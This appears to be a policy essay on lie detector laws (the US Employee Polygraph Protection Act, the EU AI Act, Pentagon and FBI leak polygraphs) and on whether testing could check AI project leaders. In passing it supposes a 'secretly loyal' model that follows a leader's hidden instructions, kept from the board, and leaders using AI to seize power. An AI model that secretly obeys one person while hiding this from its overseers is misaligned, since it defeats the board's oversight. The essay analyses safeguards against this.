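The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 would prevent most American AI companies from screening their staff for deception. It forbids private employers to require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test, or to use the results of one. It covers voice stress analysers and similar devices as well as polygraphs, so it would probably cover brain scans.

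The exception most relevant to an AI company is for investigating a specific loss, such as a theft. The employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer has good reason to suspect them, but it may not dismiss the employee just for failing or refusing the test. This exception might cover a company whose model weights had disappeared, but almost certainly not a board that was vaguely worried about its chief executive's ambitions.

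Government staff have much less protection. As the Department of Energy explains, the Act doesn't restrict public employers who test their own employees. The federal government may also test employees of defence and intelligence contractors, and employees of other contractors if their duties involve top secret information. Engineers at a private AI company could therefore face polygraph tests once the company took on classified work, although the government, not the company, would have to give the tests. According to Cumming, President Johnson issued a memorandum in the 1960s to limit polygraph testing by federal agencies, but the outgoing George W. Bush administration issued a legal opinion that the memorandum no longer bound them.

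Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A program that inferred fear from an engineer's face or voice would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a program meant to detect lies without inferring emotion. The Act does not cover a polygraph chart that an examiner scores by hand, because no AI is involved, but national employment or data protection law may still forbid the test.

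The Act classes AI polygraphs and similar tools for police, immigration and border authorities as high-risk, which means they must meet strict requirements but aren't banned. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So in both America and Europe, a secret government project would face fewer of these restrictions than a private company, even though the official in charge might be just as dangerous as a chief executive.

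### Who tests whom

American officials have recently made heavy use of their freedom to test government staff. In March 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem promised more lie detector tests to find employees who might be leaking to the media, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon is latest agency to announce leak investigation* (2025). That autumn, a draft Pentagon plan proposed random polygraph tests for more than 5,000 people in the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff. The plan set no limit on who might be tested, which suggested that it could cover everyone from four-star generals to administrative assistants, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports.

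Senior officials can be tested too. The Pentagon's leak tests in the summer of 2026 covered some of the commanders who run American military operations around the world, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. Two sources said no one had failed the questions about leaking to the media. In November, *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026) reported that the Justice Department was threatening its own top officials with lie detector tests.

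But in these cases, leaders test people below them, and the same leaders may be able to grant exemptions. According to Defense One's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025), Patel excused his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other senior staff from passing the polygraph tests that the bureau normally requires for access to its most sensitive secrets. Bongino called the report a "complete fabrication". The Washington Examiner's *Bongino slams ‘nonsensical’ report that Patel waived his FBI polygraph exam* adds that an FBI spokesperson suggested Bongino didn't need to take the test because he was a political appointee, though several lawyers disagreed.

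Leaders can also influence the questions. AlterNet's *'Alarming quest for fealty'* cites a New York Times report that FBI agents and senior staff had to say in polygraph tests and interviews whether they had "cast aspersions" on Patel, the bureau's director. Someone who answers yes may be loyal to the country but have a low opinion of him.

The Energy Department's polygraph rule allows unequal treatment even as written. An employee who refuses a test about a specific incident normally loses access to classified material, but the Secretary of Energy can make an exception. The department can also excuse anyone from its counterintelligence screening test "in the interest of national security" if the Secretary agrees. An AI company that copied these rules would let its chief executive decide who had to take the test.

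### How a detector could check a leader

A lie detector could check the head of an AI project only if somebody else controlled it. A government could pass a law requiring such leaders to take a test before they gained access to a powerful new system, and every few months afterwards. In America, the law would have to override the 1988 Act. All the leaders would answer the same few published questions, such as "Does any model follow instructions from you that it hides from the board?"

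Leaders often have real secrets to protect, but they can answer no to that question without revealing any of them. The examiner wouldn't need to know how the model worked. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) similarly suggests that better surveillance technology might establish a key fact, such as whether a person is building a bomb, without recording or leaking anything else.

The leader should have no power to choose or dismiss the examiner. Forethought also suggests giving opposition parties and allied countries the right to audit AI systems that governments use. The same outsiders could supervise a test of a government project's leader. They could bring their own device, in case the leader's staff had altered the one provided, and ask the leader to give a few false answers. A device that failed to flag these would be faulty or rigged, but a rigged device might still pass if engineers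 had designed it to recognise the practice questions.

The outsiders should all receive the result at the same time, so that the leader can't hide a bad one. Refusing the test would count as failing it. Because so many honest people would fail today's polygraph, a leader who fails should temporarily lose sole control over the system while others investigate, rather than be dismissed.

This arrangement depends on a board, court or legislature that can enforce the rules against a leader who resists. Without one, the leader can ignore the test. A body with that power can probably also insist on logs and independent review, which don't require knowing what the leader is thinking. A lie detector could therefore help people who already have some power over a leader to use that power at the right time, but it couldn't give them that power. They would need to set the rules before the leader controlled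 an AI system strong enough to make enforcement impossible.

An accurate detector could also make a leader more dangerous. Forethought points out that people could use it to prove they meant to keep a commitment, which might help rivals to cooperate but could also make threats more effective. The head of an AI project could prove to another country that he would attack its computer networks if it didn't give in. He could also prove to potential accomplices that he meant to share power with them after a coup, which might remove the good reason conspirators usually have to distrust one another.

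### Spies and whistleblowers

Suppose an examiner asks each engineer, "Have you told anyone outside the project about its work?" The true answer would be yes for a spy, but also for someone who had warned a regulator that the chief executive was building a secretly loyal model. If both said no, an accurate detector would flag them both.

A law could protect the whistleblower by authorising reports to the regulator. The examiner would then ask only about unauthorised disclosures, and she could truthfully answer no. A perfect detector would pass her, but a polygraph might not, because she would probably still be nervous about the question.

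The draft Pentagon plan would have combined random polygraph tests with agreements not to release non-public information without approval or a defined process. If an AI project did the same, staff might reasonably assume the tests were meant to catch anyone who complained to outsiders.

Fear of a polygraph test may keep people quiet even if the test is inaccurate. In the earlier example of a plot with 20 accomplices, there was an 88% chance that at least one would report it. If this fear cuts each accomplice's chance of reporting the plot from 10% to 2%, the overall chance falls to 33%. A foreign intelligence service can teach its spies about the polygraph's weaknesses, but an engineer who is thinking of reporting a plot has nobody to reassure her. Polygraph tests could therefore deter whistleblowers more than spies.

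Recordings would help prevent abuse. The Energy Department's 2006 rule requires video and audio of every examination, so a court could check later whether an examiner had asked a forbidden question. But newer devices may not require a formal examination. Oravec (2022), in *The emergence of “truth machines”*, warns that AI-based systems could collect data from employees remotely and without telling them, and that some developers have worked on "integrity scores" that follow a person over time. Employees could not refuse a test they didn't know about. Oravec argues that managers who have the choice should stop using lie detection technology and build trust and accountability between people instead.

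A less sweeping rule would allow tests only for the few people who could take control of an AI system, and forbid those people to test anyone else. The project could no longer screen its staff for spies, but that is a small loss when nearly everyone the test flags is innocent. Opponents of building better detectors would reply that a leader who wanted to break the rule could get the same device. This objection is weak for the polygraph, which any government can already buy, but much stronger for a new device that worked, which leaders could use against potential whistleblowers.
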